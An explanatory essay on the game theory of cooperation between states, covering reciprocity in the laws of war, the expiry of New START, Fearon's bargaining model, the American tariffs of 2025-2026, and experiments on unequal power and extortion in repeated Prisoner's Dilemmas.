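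| 8 | Treatment of civilians | Any armed soldier |

Morrow explains the ranking by the risk of misreading the other side's moves, which is also a problem for tit-for-tat. If a soldier shoots a prisoner against orders, the enemy may take it for policy and retaliate, which can start a feud that neither government wanted. A gas attack leaves much less doubt about who decided on it. Civilians are at the bottom of the table partly because they often cannot retaliate.

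Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, found that reciprocity was stronger when both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty. By his later estimate, their responses were 28% to 162% stronger than in other cases. Democracies that had ratified complied more than those that had not, but ratification alone made no difference to other states' compliance. On the four subjects at the top of the table, both sides complied fully in 57% of cases when both had ratified and in 37% when neither had. That comparison probably overstates the treaties' effect, because the second group includes every case of aerial bombing, for which no treaty has ever come into force.

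States rarely held back when the enemy did not. In most of the exceptions, the restrained side had little means of responding, as when North Korea could not bomb its enemies' cities during the Korean War. Morrow found only seven cases in which a state chose restraint despite frequent major violations by the enemy, all concerning the wounded. He also found no sign that states regularly answered violations on one subject with violations on another, which may have helped some rules survive while others broke down.

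Germany treated prisoners from different enemy states very differently in the Second World War. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's book, reports that about 4% of captured soldiers from the Western powers died in German camps, compared with 57% of captured Soviet soldiers. Morrow argues that this was because Germany and the Western powers had all ratified the relevant treaties and the Soviet Union had not. But Germany was also fighting a war of annihilation in the east, against people its leaders considered racially inferior, and would probably have treated Soviet prisoners brutally whatever treaties their government had ratified.

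The main limitation of Morrow's data is that each score covers a whole war, so the scores show that enemies behaved alike but not which acted first. He used a statistical correction to allow for each side influencing the other. Many atrocities also went unrecorded, and for some cases the researchers had to assume a standard level of violations. Morrow accepts that when both sides comply, the data cannot show whether self-restraint or fear of retaliation was the reason. Chilton adds that almost every state has now ratified the Geneva Conventions of 1949, so ratification no longer helps much in predicting how a state will behave.

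### Do states sign only what they would do anyway?

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued more generally in a 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, that states may comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them. For example, a government that plans to keep 1,000 missiles can sign a limit of 1,000 and never break it. Their article was a response to scholars who had observed that states obey most treaties, although treaties rarely provide for punishment, and had inferred that enforcement matters little.

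A treaty's depth is the size of the change it requires. A deeper treaty offers larger gains from cooperation, but it usually also makes cheating more tempting, so it needs stronger punishment. If a treaty requires almost nothing, a state gains barely more by cheating than by cooperating, and even a very impatient state will keep it. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean that governments avoid the treaties they would be tempted to break.

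A dispute over the effect of International Monetary Fund rules shows how hard this is to settle. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states that had accepted a duty not to restrict payments for foreign trade imposed fewer restrictions than other states. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the states that accepted the duty were already different, and that most of the apparent effect disappeared once she allowed for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared states that had accepted the duty with otherwise similar states that had not, and still found an effect. But this kind of matching can only allow for differences that researchers can measure, and they cannot measure a government's private intentions.

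Morrow's results are mixed evidence on the selection objection, which holds that treaties only record what states already planned to do. He treats ratification by a democracy as a signal of what it already intends, which concedes part of the objection. Non-democracies that attached reservations to a treaty also committed more violations than those that did not, as if they had announced their intentions in advance. But states responded more strongly to violations when their enemy had ratified too, which would be surprising if treaties only recorded plans. The best reply to the objection is therefore that a state's conduct depends on the other side's commitment as well as its own. This reply isn't conclusive, because pairs of states that both ratify may differ from other pairs in ways the data miss.

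An experiment can avoid the problem by assigning the conditions at random. Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* used a survey experiment to test whether public opinion creates pressure to obey the laws of war. The results gave qualified support to the idea that democracies may comply when they expect the other side to do the same. But answering a survey is very different from deciding how to fight.

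### The end of New START

The United States and Russia can each destroy the other, so both can retaliate. Their last treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, New START, came into force in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and the two exchanged detailed data and thousands of notifications.

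Verification broke down before the limits did. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would stay within the limits. The United States responded in kind. It stopped sharing its detailed half-yearly data in March, and in June it ended most notifications and withdrew the visas of Russian inspectors. It offered to reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance.

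This was specific reciprocity much as the models describe it. The response was proportionate and left Russia a clear way to resume cooperation. Russia did not do so, probably because it cared less about American data than about its conflict with Washington over Ukraine, and a response in kind deters only if the other side values what it loses.

The limits themselves seem to have held better. The US State Department reported in January 2025 that Russia had probably stayed close to the warhead limit in 2024, and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. The department could not be certain without inspections, because satellite images show silos and submarines but not how many warheads each missile carries.

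New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021, so both knew it would end on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two sides made no formal agreement. Congress had already provided $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the Navy had closed to meet the treaty's limits, but had barred the Pentagon from committing the money before March 2026.

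When the treaty expired, Trump called for a new and better one instead of an extension. The Russian foreign ministry said the two sides were no longer bound, but within a week Foreign Minister Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. The two governments also agreed to reopen high-level talks between their armed forces.

Reliable information was the first of Axelrod and Keohane's four conditions to fail. Quick feedback suffered too, because neither government could respond promptly to an increase in warheads that it could not detect. The time horizon then shortened as the treaty neared its fixed end date with no successor. Stakes were less of a problem, since a few hundred extra warheads would not have let either side disarm the other. The number of players also mattered, because Washington wanted any new agreement to include China, which was expanding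 its arsenal and had refused to join. Lavrov's offer preserved the threat of retaliation but did not restore the inspections that would show either side when to retaliate.

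## How unequal power shapes the terms of cooperation

Few pairs of states are as evenly matched as the United States and Russia are in nuclear weapons. In most disputes, one side could manage without an agreement more easily than the other, and this affects the terms they agree to. The tariff example left this out, because each state got 3 points a round for cooperating and neither could ask for 4.

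Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that theorists of cooperation had started a step too late. On almost any subject, both sides would prefer many possible agreements to none, but they rank those agreements differently. They therefore have to settle on one before they can worry about whether the other side will keep it. Fearon thought most problems involved first a choice between rival agreements and then a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas other scholars had tended to ask which of the two a given problem was.

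### Holding out for a better deal

In Fearon's model, two states can share a benefit worth 1 point a year. State 1 gets a share z and state 2 gets the rest, 1 − z. Only two divisions are possible, and each state prefers a different one and waits for the other to give in. Until one does, they do not cooperate, and state 1 loses c₁ points a year while state 2 loses c₂. Once they have agreed, each is tempted to cheat, and both follow grim trigger.

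When states care more about the future, an agreement is easier to enforce, as in any repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but harder to reach. Fearon measures this with a discount rate, r, the yearly rate at which a state marks down later payoffs, so a low r means a long shadow of the future. Suppose the better division is worth 0.2 points a year more to a state than the worse one. Having it forever is worth an extra 0.2/r, which is 2 points if r is 10% and 4 points if r is 5%. The state loses about the same from another month without an agreement at either rate, so a state that cares more about the future has more reason to hold out.

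In one of Fearon's examples, the winner takes the whole benefit of 1 point a year, and each state loses 5 points a year until they agree. An agreement therefore leaves the winner 6 points a year better off and the loser 5. If the discount rate, r, is 10% a year, the states take a year on average to agree and have a 63% chance of agreeing within the first year. If r is 5%, the average wait doubles and the chance falls to 39%. These figures are for the slowest equilibrium, and in others the states agree sooner.

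Governments usually take much longer to agree on lasting trade rules than on brief joint action, such as buying a currency to steady its price. In the Kennedy Round of GATT trade talks, governments made the decisive concessions only in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. They expected the new rules to bind them for years, so each had reason to wait and see whether the others would concede first.

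Fearon also reinterprets the arms race of the 1950s as a standoff over the terms of an agreement, rather than a case of Deadlock in which American leaders preferred building weapons to any agreement. In June 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads this as evidence that Dulles thought the race was costly and expected the Soviet Union to give in first. If so, both sides could have gained from an agreement. One memo is weak evidence of a government's motives, and Fearon offered his cases only as a preliminary assessment, because discount rates are very hard to measure.

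The model produces delays partly because it allows only two possible divisions. In standard bargaining models, states that can propose any compromise and know each other's costs agree at once. Delay can still occur when neither side knows how badly the other needs an agreement, because a state can then wait to show that it doesn't need one.

Fearon calls a state more powerful on an issue if it loses less by going without an agreement. When each state knows only its own cost of going without one, which is between 1 and 2 points a year, the more powerful state gets the terms it wants by waiting longer. With r at 10%, a state with a cost of 2 gives in immediately, one with a cost of 1.5 holds out for about 4 years, and one with a cost of 1.1 holds out for about 17. This result depends on the uncertainty. When both costs are known, the more powerful state oddly tends to give in sooner in the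 slow equilibria, because each side's chance of conceding has to leave the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. The link between power and terms is more secure in the second phase, when the states have to enforce what they agreed.

### Why a lopsided agreement may be the one that holds

State 1 will keep the agreement if

rΔ ≤ ln((a + c₁)/(a − z)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the symbols have these meanings:

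| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | Discount rate: how fast state 1 marks down later payoffs |
| Δ | Detection lag: how long state 2 takes to notice cheating and respond |
| a | What state 1 gets per year by cheating while state 2 cooperates (more than 1) |
| c₁ | What state 1 loses per year when there is no cooperation |
| z | State 1's share of the benefit from cooperation |

This is another form of the grim-trigger threshold, with T = a, R = z, P = −c₁ and each round lasting as long as the detection lag. The condition for State 2 is the same, except that c₂ replaces c₁ and 1 − z replaces z.

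The right-hand side is the largest value of rΔ at which a state still has no reason to cheat. An agreement holds only if rΔ is within both states' limits. The table gives these limits when a is 2 and state 2 loses one point a year without cooperation.

| Cost to state 1 of no cooperation (c₁) | State 1's share | State 2's share | State 1's limit | State 2's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
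| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

In the first row, the two states are equally powerful and share the benefit equally. With r at 10%, a limit of 0.69 means the agreement survives as long as each side responds to cheating within 6.9 years. If c₁ falls to 0, state 1 has less to fear from a breakdown, and an equal split survives only if each side responds within 2.9 years.

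A larger share gives state 1 a reason to comply again, because it has more to lose. With nine-tenths of the benefit, its limit rises back to 0.60. State 2's tenth is still better than losing a point a year without an agreement, and its limit is 0.46. If rΔ is 0.4, state 1 would cheat on an equal split, but both states would keep the nine-to-one agreement.

The easiest division to enforce is now four to one, with a limit of 0.51 for both states. This is lower than the 0.69 for two equals because the states' combined cost of going without cooperation has fallen from 2 points to 1. If state 2's cost had instead risen to 2 as state 1's fell to 0, an agreement that gave state 1 the entire benefit would have had a limit of 0.69 for both. Cooperation can therefore remain as durable as before when dependence shifts from one state to the other, while the stronger state takes more of the gains. It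 would take a larger gap in power to leave no terms that both states would keep.

If the lopsided agreement is the only enforceable one, state 2 gains nothing by holding out and should accept it at once. The state that needs the agreement more is also more likely to give in to extortion of the kind Press and Dyson described.

Fearon's model does not include voters who would punish a government for accepting humiliating terms, or the risk that one concession invites demands from other states. Either could make a weak state refuse an agreement that, according to the formula, it should keep.

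### The American tariffs of 2025 and 2026

Fearon observed that in the trade disputes of his time, one state, typically the United States, threatened a costly trade war unless others offered better access to their markets. President Trump's second-term tariffs are a much larger example of this. They allow a comparison between China, which retaliated heavily, and partners that mostly negotiated.

Soon after taking office in 2025, Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese goods, and then at least 10% on imports from everywhere (Brantingham, Blodger and colleagues, 2026, *The Supreme Court Update*). In April he announced higher rates for many countries but soon paused most of them after the bond market fell.

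China raised its own tariffs in response. By mid-April 2025 the American rate on most Chinese goods had reached 145% and the Chinese rate on American goods 125%. China also began to require licences for exports of several rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets and electronics. The two governments soon lowered the tariffs, but the dispute escalated again in the autumn before they agreed a truce in late October. AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) explains that if the truce lapsed, a return of the Chinese export controls could hurt the United States by stopping production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets. In Fearon's terms, China had found a way to raise c₁.

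The European Union accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its goods in the summer of 2025, agreed to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods, and suspended the retaliation it had prepared. Japan and South Korea also accepted 15% tariffs and promised large investments in the United States.

American courts then removed the legal basis for the tariffs. Trump had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that this law does not let a president impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). Four days later, a temporary 10% tariff on imports from all countries took effect under a different law (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*). In May a trade court ruled two to one that this tariff also exceeded the president's powers.

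The administration then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that the United States considers unreasonable. In July, Seth (2026) reported in *Liberation Day 2.0?* on new duties against China and more than 50 other countries, this time over forced labour. Almazora (2026) gives the rates as 10% and 12.5% in *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*.

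On 25 November the US Trade Representative's office announced findings against 14 economies for producing more manufactured goods than demand justifies (USTR, 2026). Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) lists the proposed ceilings.

| Economy | Proposed ceiling | How the ceiling could change |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 35% | 20% if it concludes a trade agreement |
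| India | 25% | 17% if it concludes a trade agreement |
| Singapore | 20% | 10% if it concludes a trade agreement |
| China | 20% | Up to 40% if the truce fails |
| Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | 18% | No reduction on offer |
| European Union, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan | 15% | Already reflects an agreement |

None of these tariffs is in force, and they would take effect only after a hearing on 25 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). Vietnam has the highest ceiling in the table, but many Chinese goods would still face the highest total tariffs, because China's 20% would be added to duties of roughly 25% dating from 2018.

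Retaliation therefore did not win China lower tariffs than those on the partners that gave in, but China's terms are much closer to an exchange between equals. The European Union opened its market further and accepted a higher American tariff than it had faced before 2025. China kept a 10% tariff on American goods and suspended another 24%, which it can bring back. After a summit in September 2026, the two governments proposed tariff cuts on $60 billion of trade, about $30 billion on each side, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

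The timing also fits Fearon's model fairly well. The European Union, Japan and South Korea settled within months, while the United States and China have been negotiating for more than a year and a half and still have only a truce. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that a joint Board of Trade held its first meeting on 13 November, and that the two presidents met six days later for the third time that year. They still disagreed about advanced AI chips and export controls. But Washington also treats China as a military rival, which gives the two countries more to argue about and could by itself explain the delay.

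The latest extension of the truce lasts only until 10 January 2027 and also prolongs China's pause on its rare-earth controls (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). A short truce is easier to agree on than a permanent settlement because less depends on its terms, but it leaves both sides preparing for the next dispute. *The US-China trade war seems to have subsided* (2026) argues that neither government has given the other the assurances that would limit new hostilities, and that both are trying to gain an advantage first. When the United States announced its November findings, China rejected them but did not immediately retaliate, according to The National's *US proposes tariffs on trade partners including China, India and EU* (2026). China had already warned that it might adjust its own tariffs if Section 301 duties replaced the ones the Supreme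 Court had struck down.

The ability to hurt the other side matters less if a government is unwilling to bear the consequences. The European Union has an economy large enough to do the United States serious harm, yet it gave up its planned retaliation. One likely reason is that many of its members depend on American military protection, so they could lose more than trade in a quarrel. Another is that its member governments would have had to stay united while the United States retaliated against each country's exports.

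In the summer of 2026 the United States put a 50% tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods, and Canada responded with tariffs of its own, even though its economy is much smaller. The American government later eased the tariff for nine groups of products. Canada's retaliation might have caused this, but the easing also came shortly before the November midterm elections, when the American government had its own reasons to lower prices.

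The United States pays part of the cost of its tariffs even if nobody retaliates. Almazora reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that American businesses and households bore about 90% of the cost of the 2025 tariffs. Trump had already paused some of them in response to the bond market. The cost to the United States of going without cooperation was therefore well above zero, though low compared with its partners' costs.

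The Supreme Court ruling is a partial test of whether lopsided agreements last. It removed the tariffs that had pushed partners into making concessions, which weakened their reason to stay. The duties proposed in November still stayed within the 15% ceilings in the agreements with the European Union, Japan and South Korea. A strong state has good reason to keep an agreement that favours it, as the formula implies. Its partners also had reason to keep the agreements, because the United States was already preparing new tariffs under other laws. The evidence is still weak, since the proposed duties aren't final and the agreements are little more than a year old.

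A partner that gains by giving in may also harm the others. In *The Instability of Globalization*, written during an earlier round of American tariffs in 2018, Krapohl, Ocelík and Walentek simulated trade as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between every pair of WTO members, using data on the size and competitiveness of their markets. In their simulations, even the United States suffered heavy losses from protectionism if other countries retaliated firmly. If the others tried to save cooperation by being generous, the protectionist state could exploit them, and more states might then copy it. The simulated countries follow fixed strategies and do not need American troops, so the result is better evidence of what joint retaliation could achieve than of whether governments would attempt it. By setting tariff rates country by country, Washington also gives each partner a reason to settle before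 the others do.

### Why weaker states avoid depending on stronger ones

Cooperation can change how much each state would lose without it, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. Suppose a country opens its market and lets some industries close, while others build factories to serve one foreign customer. It will then lose more if that customer leaves. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, calls such large and hard-to-reverse changes deep cooperation, and smaller changes that a state can undo shallow cooperation. Deep cooperation weakens a state's outside option, which is what it could get if cooperation ended, and weakens it much more for some states than for others.

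In the four-to-one example, where c₁ is 0, that division is the only one both states would keep if rΔ is 0.51. Suppose state 2 now adapts its economy to state 1's market, and its cost of going without cooperation rises from 1 to 1.25. It would then keep an agreement that gave it only 0.05 points a year instead of 0.2. State 1 can threaten to leave unless it gets better terms, and state 2 has little choice but to agree. Even if the deeper agreement creates larger total gains, state 2 may end up with less than it had before. A government that foresees this may prefer a shallow agreement.

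One Canadian opponent of the 1988 free trade agreement with the United States warned in a pamphlet that once Canadian industry had adapted, the Americans could threaten to cancel the agreement to extract further concessions. Canada signed anyway, and made most of the concessions in the negotiations. The American tariffs of 2025 and 2026, which came after decades of close integration, look much like what the opponents feared. But Canada also gained from trade in the meantime, and it did not simply accept the new demands.

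Urpelainen shows that having the stronger state compensate the weaker one in advance may not solve this problem, even when the joint gains are large enough to pay for it. Governments often cannot tell how badly a partner would suffer if cooperation ended, because that depends on private information, such as whether its factories could serve other customers. A state that could leave with little loss therefore has reason to pretend that it couldn't. Claiming to be vulnerable might win it compensation if its partner could also leave with little loss, or save it from having to pay if its partner is truly vulnerable.

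Any state would claim to need protection, so others have no reason to believe the claim, and talks alone do not reveal who needs it. As a result, in Urpelainen's model, states that would lose little by leaving fail to reach deep agreements with vulnerable ones, and the more vulnerable state sometimes compensates the less vulnerable one. He sees Canada's concessions in 1988 as consistent with this. But a simpler explanation is that Canada gave more because it wanted access to a market about ten times the size of its own.

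Large states can also fear that a partner will have good alternatives to cooperating with them. In talks between 1983 and 1985 on building a fighter aircraft together, France worried that West Germany would learn enough from the project to make and export aircraft on its own. West Germany wanted an equal partnership, but France would not offer one without a substantial payment, and the two failed to agree.

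A state could prove its vulnerability by doing something that a less vulnerable state would find hard to imitate. Urpelainen doubts that many such actions exist, because states that can easily leave an agreement usually find other adjustments easier too. Handing decisions to an international organisation could prevent later demands for better terms, but only if the organisation can carry out the policy itself. The WTO, for example, can rule that a tariff breaks its rules but cannot lower it.

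A weaker state can also reduce its vulnerability by finding other partners. An exporter loses less from a sudden American tariff if it can sell the same goods in Europe or Asia. In Fearon's terms, this lowers c₂, so the state can refuse terms it would otherwise have to accept. Other partners offer no protection when the stronger state controls something no one else can supply.

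## When retaliation cannot hurt the stronger side

In Fearon's model, a stronger state keeps a lopsided agreement because it would lose its large share if the agreement collapsed. But it has much less reason to keep its word if it can get nearly as much without the weaker state's cooperation.

In the tariff example, now with A as the stronger state, each state has its own threshold for δ when their payoffs differ. Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2026), in *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players*, state the condition separately for each player in a game where one may be more tempted or less patient than the other. Each player's threshold is the grim-trigger threshold, (T − R)/(T − P), calculated with that player's own payoffs. They give both players the same P, but the formula also works when P differs. An agreement lasts only if each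 state's δ reaches its own threshold, so it fails if A's δ is too low, however high B's is.

### How much the weaker side can take away

If A has other suppliers, other customers or good defences, it may do better than B when cooperation ends. The table shows how A's threshold changes as A's P rises, with T fixed at 5 and R at 3. The last column shows how many rounds B would have to withhold cooperation to cancel A's 2-point gain from a single defection, if δ is 0.9.

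| A's payoff from mutual defection (P) | A's loss per round of punishment (R − P) | A's threshold | Rounds of punishment needed at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 6 |
| 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.87 | 13 |
| 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.91 | No number is enough |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | No number is enough |

At P = 3, the threshold is 1, so no δ below 1 is high enough to sustain cooperation. If P is above 3, A prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so the game is Deadlock for A even if B still wants an agreement.

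A's wealth and military strength do not appear in the formula. If A received 100 extra points whatever the two states did, its threshold would still be 0.5. The relevant quantity is R − P, B's retaliation capacity, which is the value to A of everything B can withhold or destroy. A small country that controls a mineral A cannot buy elsewhere may have more retaliation capacity than a large country whose exports A can easily replace.

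The punishment also hurts B. If A's P is 2.7 and B's is still 1, A loses 0.3 points and B loses 2 in each round of mutual defection. B would have to accept that loss for 13 rounds to make one defection by A unprofitable.

### Retaliation the weaker side will not carry out

Sometimes retaliation would hurt A badly, but B has good reason not to retaliate. Suppose A has the standard payoffs but B has those of Chicken, so that when A defects, B gets 1 point by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Permanent retaliation would deter A if δ is at least 0.5, but once A has defected, B does better by giving way. If A expects this, it can defect in every round and collect 5 points each time.

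The table compares this problem with the case in which retaliation hardly affects A.

| Problem | A's payoffs (T, R, P, S) | B's payoffs (T, R, P, S) | What follows a defection by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation hardly hurts A | 5, 3, 2.8, 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | B retaliates, and A gets 2.8 a round instead of 3 |
| Retaliation hurts B too much | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5, 3, 0, 1 | B gives way, and A gets 5 a round |

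Proving its resolve helps a government that can do real harm but would suffer for it, not one that can do little harm. At δ = 0.9, B would come out ahead by retaliating for as many as ten rounds if A then returned to cooperation for good, since 3 points a round later would outweigh the 1 point a round B gave up. Two rounds would be enough to cancel A's gain. But A may not believe that B will hold out, or A may hold out longer.

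Scholars of nuclear deterrence disagree about which payoffs apply. Giacomello and Lambertini (2016), in *Defensive weapons and star wars*, explain that the classical theory usually assumes the payoffs of the game Chicken. A later school, perfect deterrence theory, holds that a country may prefer war to backing down alone, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. On this second view, a threat to retaliate is believable because the victim would want to carry it out. Which view is right probably depends on what the attacker demands, since a government might fight to survive but not to save a trade concession.

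### When the weaker side has little to give

A partner can also be weak because its cooperation is worth little. In *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025) study a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can give up an amount c of its own payoff to help the other. The strong player's help is worth (1 + α)b to the weak player, and the weak player's help is worth (1 − α)b to the strong one, where α measures the inequality between them and is 0 for equals. If both cooperate, their benefits total 2b however unequal they are.

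The strong player gets (1 − α)b by defecting alone, (1 − α)b − c from mutual cooperation and nothing from mutual defection. Its threshold is therefore

c/((1 − α)b).

Colnaghi and colleagues show that cooperation between unequal tit-for-tat players is stable only if the chance of another round exceeds a threshold. With a benefit of b = 1 and a cost of c = 0.4, the threshold is 0.4 for equals and 0.8 when the inequality α is 0.5. From α = 0.6, cooperation is unstable however likely another round is, because the weak player's help is worth no more to the strong player than the cost of helping in return. The weak player's own threshold at α = 0.5 is only about 0.27, but that makes no difference if the strong player defects.

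They conclude that reciprocity needs a more equal distribution of the benefits of cooperation. This is compatible with Fearon, whose lopsided deals favour the stronger state, because the weak player in this model gains more from cooperation, and making the gains more equal means giving more to the strong player. Suppose that at α = 0.6 the weak player added a payment of 0.3 to its help in every round. The strong player's threshold would fall from 1 to about 0.57, and the weak player's would be about 0.44. The model does not allow such payments, so a weak player has no way to make itself worth keeping as a partner.

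The model is also limited to players who either follow tit-for-tat or always defect, never misread a move, and can punish only by withholding help. A weak state that could also do damage would have more influence than (1 − α)b indicates.

Colnaghi and colleagues also tested a version of Chicken in which two people have to clear a snowdrift, and either can do the whole job if the other refuses. Each player was sometimes strong and sometimes weak. When further rounds were unlikely, the most successful strategy was to play tit-for-tat with equals and stronger partners but always defect against weaker ones. If both players follow this strategy, a weak player paired with a strong one does all the work in the first round, which at α = 0.5 still leaves the weak player 0.7 points better off than if nobody had worked. The arrangement suits players who will soon be strong themselves, but a small state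 cannot usually expect to change places with a great power.

### Shields against retaliation

A defence that blocks retaliation directly raises its owner's P. In 2002 the United States began deploying a new missile defence system, arguing that a system that only reduces damage from an incoming strike threatens nobody. Russia and China condemned the plans in 2008 as destabilising.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, use a repeated game in which two countries choose between peace and attack, and any attack leads to permanent war. If one side has a shield, its first-round gain from attacking a peaceful rival stays the same, but its payoff in every later round of war rises, because the shield protects an aggressor from retaliation as well as a victim from aggression. This makes peace harder to sustain.

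Permanent war is an odd assumption for nuclear powers, which might not survive the first exchange. Giacomello and Lambertini instead assume one round of severe punishment, after which peace can resume. In their model, the threshold for country i is

z(1 − sⱼ)² / (4(1 − sᵢ)²),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the effectiveness of the two countries' shields, from 0 to 1, and z measures how much a country values harming its rival relative to avoiding harm itself. If z is 1, both thresholds are 0.25 when neither country has a shield, and they stay at 0.25 when both have equally good ones. If only one country has a shield and it is 30% effective, that country's threshold rises to 0.51 while its rival's falls to 0.12. At 50% the owner's threshold reaches 1. The shield does not have to be anywhere near perfect to remove the owner's reason for restraint, although the exact figures depend heavily on how the model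 values damage.

This reasoning leaves out fear. A country that would prefer peace may still attack because it expects its rival to attack first. A shield can reduce that fear by limiting the damage from a surprise attack. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that it can then make peace easier to sustain, but probably not between patient countries, because the reassurance matters only in the first round of a war while the protection from retaliation lasts through every later round. According to Giacomello and Lambertini, however, work in perfect deterrence theory finds that a one-sided shield strengthens deterrence, though it may leave the other side dissatisfied with the existing order.

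*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008), by the same two economists who studied shields, extends the argument about fear to unequal armies. Suppose two equal rivals each value lasting peace at 80 points and a successful surprise attack at 50. Neither wants to attack a rival it trusts to stay peaceful. A country gets 10 points if both attack at the same time and −25 if its rival catches it unprepared. Compared with attacking, staying peaceful therefore gains a country 30 points if its rival is also peaceful and loses it 35 if its rival attacks. In the model, even slight differences in how the two rivals see their situation then lead to war.

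Suppose one of two countries becomes overwhelmingly strong. It no longer fears a surprise attack, and the weaker country gains nothing by striking first. Peace is worth 80 points to the strong country, and the prize it could seize is worth 100. If the weaker country could still do 30 points of damage, an attack would be worth only 70, so the strong country would not attack. If the weaker country could do only 10 points of damage, an attack would be worth 90 and peace would fail. Inequality can therefore help keep the peace where fear is the main cause of war, but only while the weaker side can do enough damage to make an attack worth less than peace.

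### An experiment on the power to replace a partner

Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, tested how people behave when they have more power than their partners. 167 biology students in Germany played 60 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, earning 10 cents a point.

In every group, a central player had a separate game with each of two partners, who did not play each other. In 17 groups, that was the only difference between the players. In the other 29, a fourth student waited without playing or earning anything. After every ten rounds, the central player could replace one partner with the waiting student. Everyone knew these rules and could see what the others had done, but nobody knew exactly how long the game would last.

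The researchers called a central player extortionate if the player cooperated at least 10% less than the partners did and the more cooperative partner earned more than the less cooperative one. Only 1 of the 17 central players without the power to replace partners met both conditions, compared with 13 of the 29 with that power. The table shows average earnings in cents per round of each game.

| Groups | Central player | Partners |
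|---|---|---|
| No power to replace (17 groups) | 20.7 | 18.8 |
| Power to replace (29 groups) | 24.3 | 19.4 |
| of which extortionate (13 groups) | 27.1 | 16.1 |
| of which not extortionate (16 groups) | 22.1 | 22.1 |

Extortionate players cooperated in 37% of rounds and their partners in 59%. The extortionate players behaved much as Press and Dyson's theory of extortion predicts, since a partner who cooperated more also gained, but the extortioner gained even more. The few partners who resisted were usually replaced soon afterwards, and in questionnaires many of the replaced students seemed to regret how they had started.

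The central player could replace partners, but still fell to 10 cents if a partner defected in return. A partner who was replaced earned nothing, however, so retaliation had become much more costly for the partners. The experiment is therefore evidence about weak players who can retaliate but find it too costly. It does not show what people do when retaliation cannot hurt them.

Partners cooperated more often when the central player could replace them (55% of rounds) than when the central player could not (42%), and central players also cooperated slightly more. Slightly more than half of the players with this power did not become extortioners. Those who did earned more than the others but less than the 30 cents that steady mutual cooperation would have brought. The extortioners' higher earnings may be partly due to the partners they happened to have, because players chose for themselves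 whether to extort.

### Why some studies find no harm from unequal power

Other experiments gave some players more power to punish, with quite different results. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) describes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 120 people, in which anyone could pay one unit after each round to fine their partner. A weak player's fine took one unit from the partner, and a strong player's took four. Players could also sit out a round, so a strong player could not force a weak one to take part.

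In unequal pairs, weak players cooperated in 77% of rounds and strong players in 78%. The rate was 70% between two weak players and 84% between two strong ones. Both types cooperated more with a strong partner, as they would if they feared its fines. But defectors who had just paid a fine were no more likely to start cooperating. They most often returned to cooperation after their partner had cooperated. When weak players had cooperated and a strong partner had defected, they paid to fine the partner 31% of the time, even though it could fine them four times as heavily in return.

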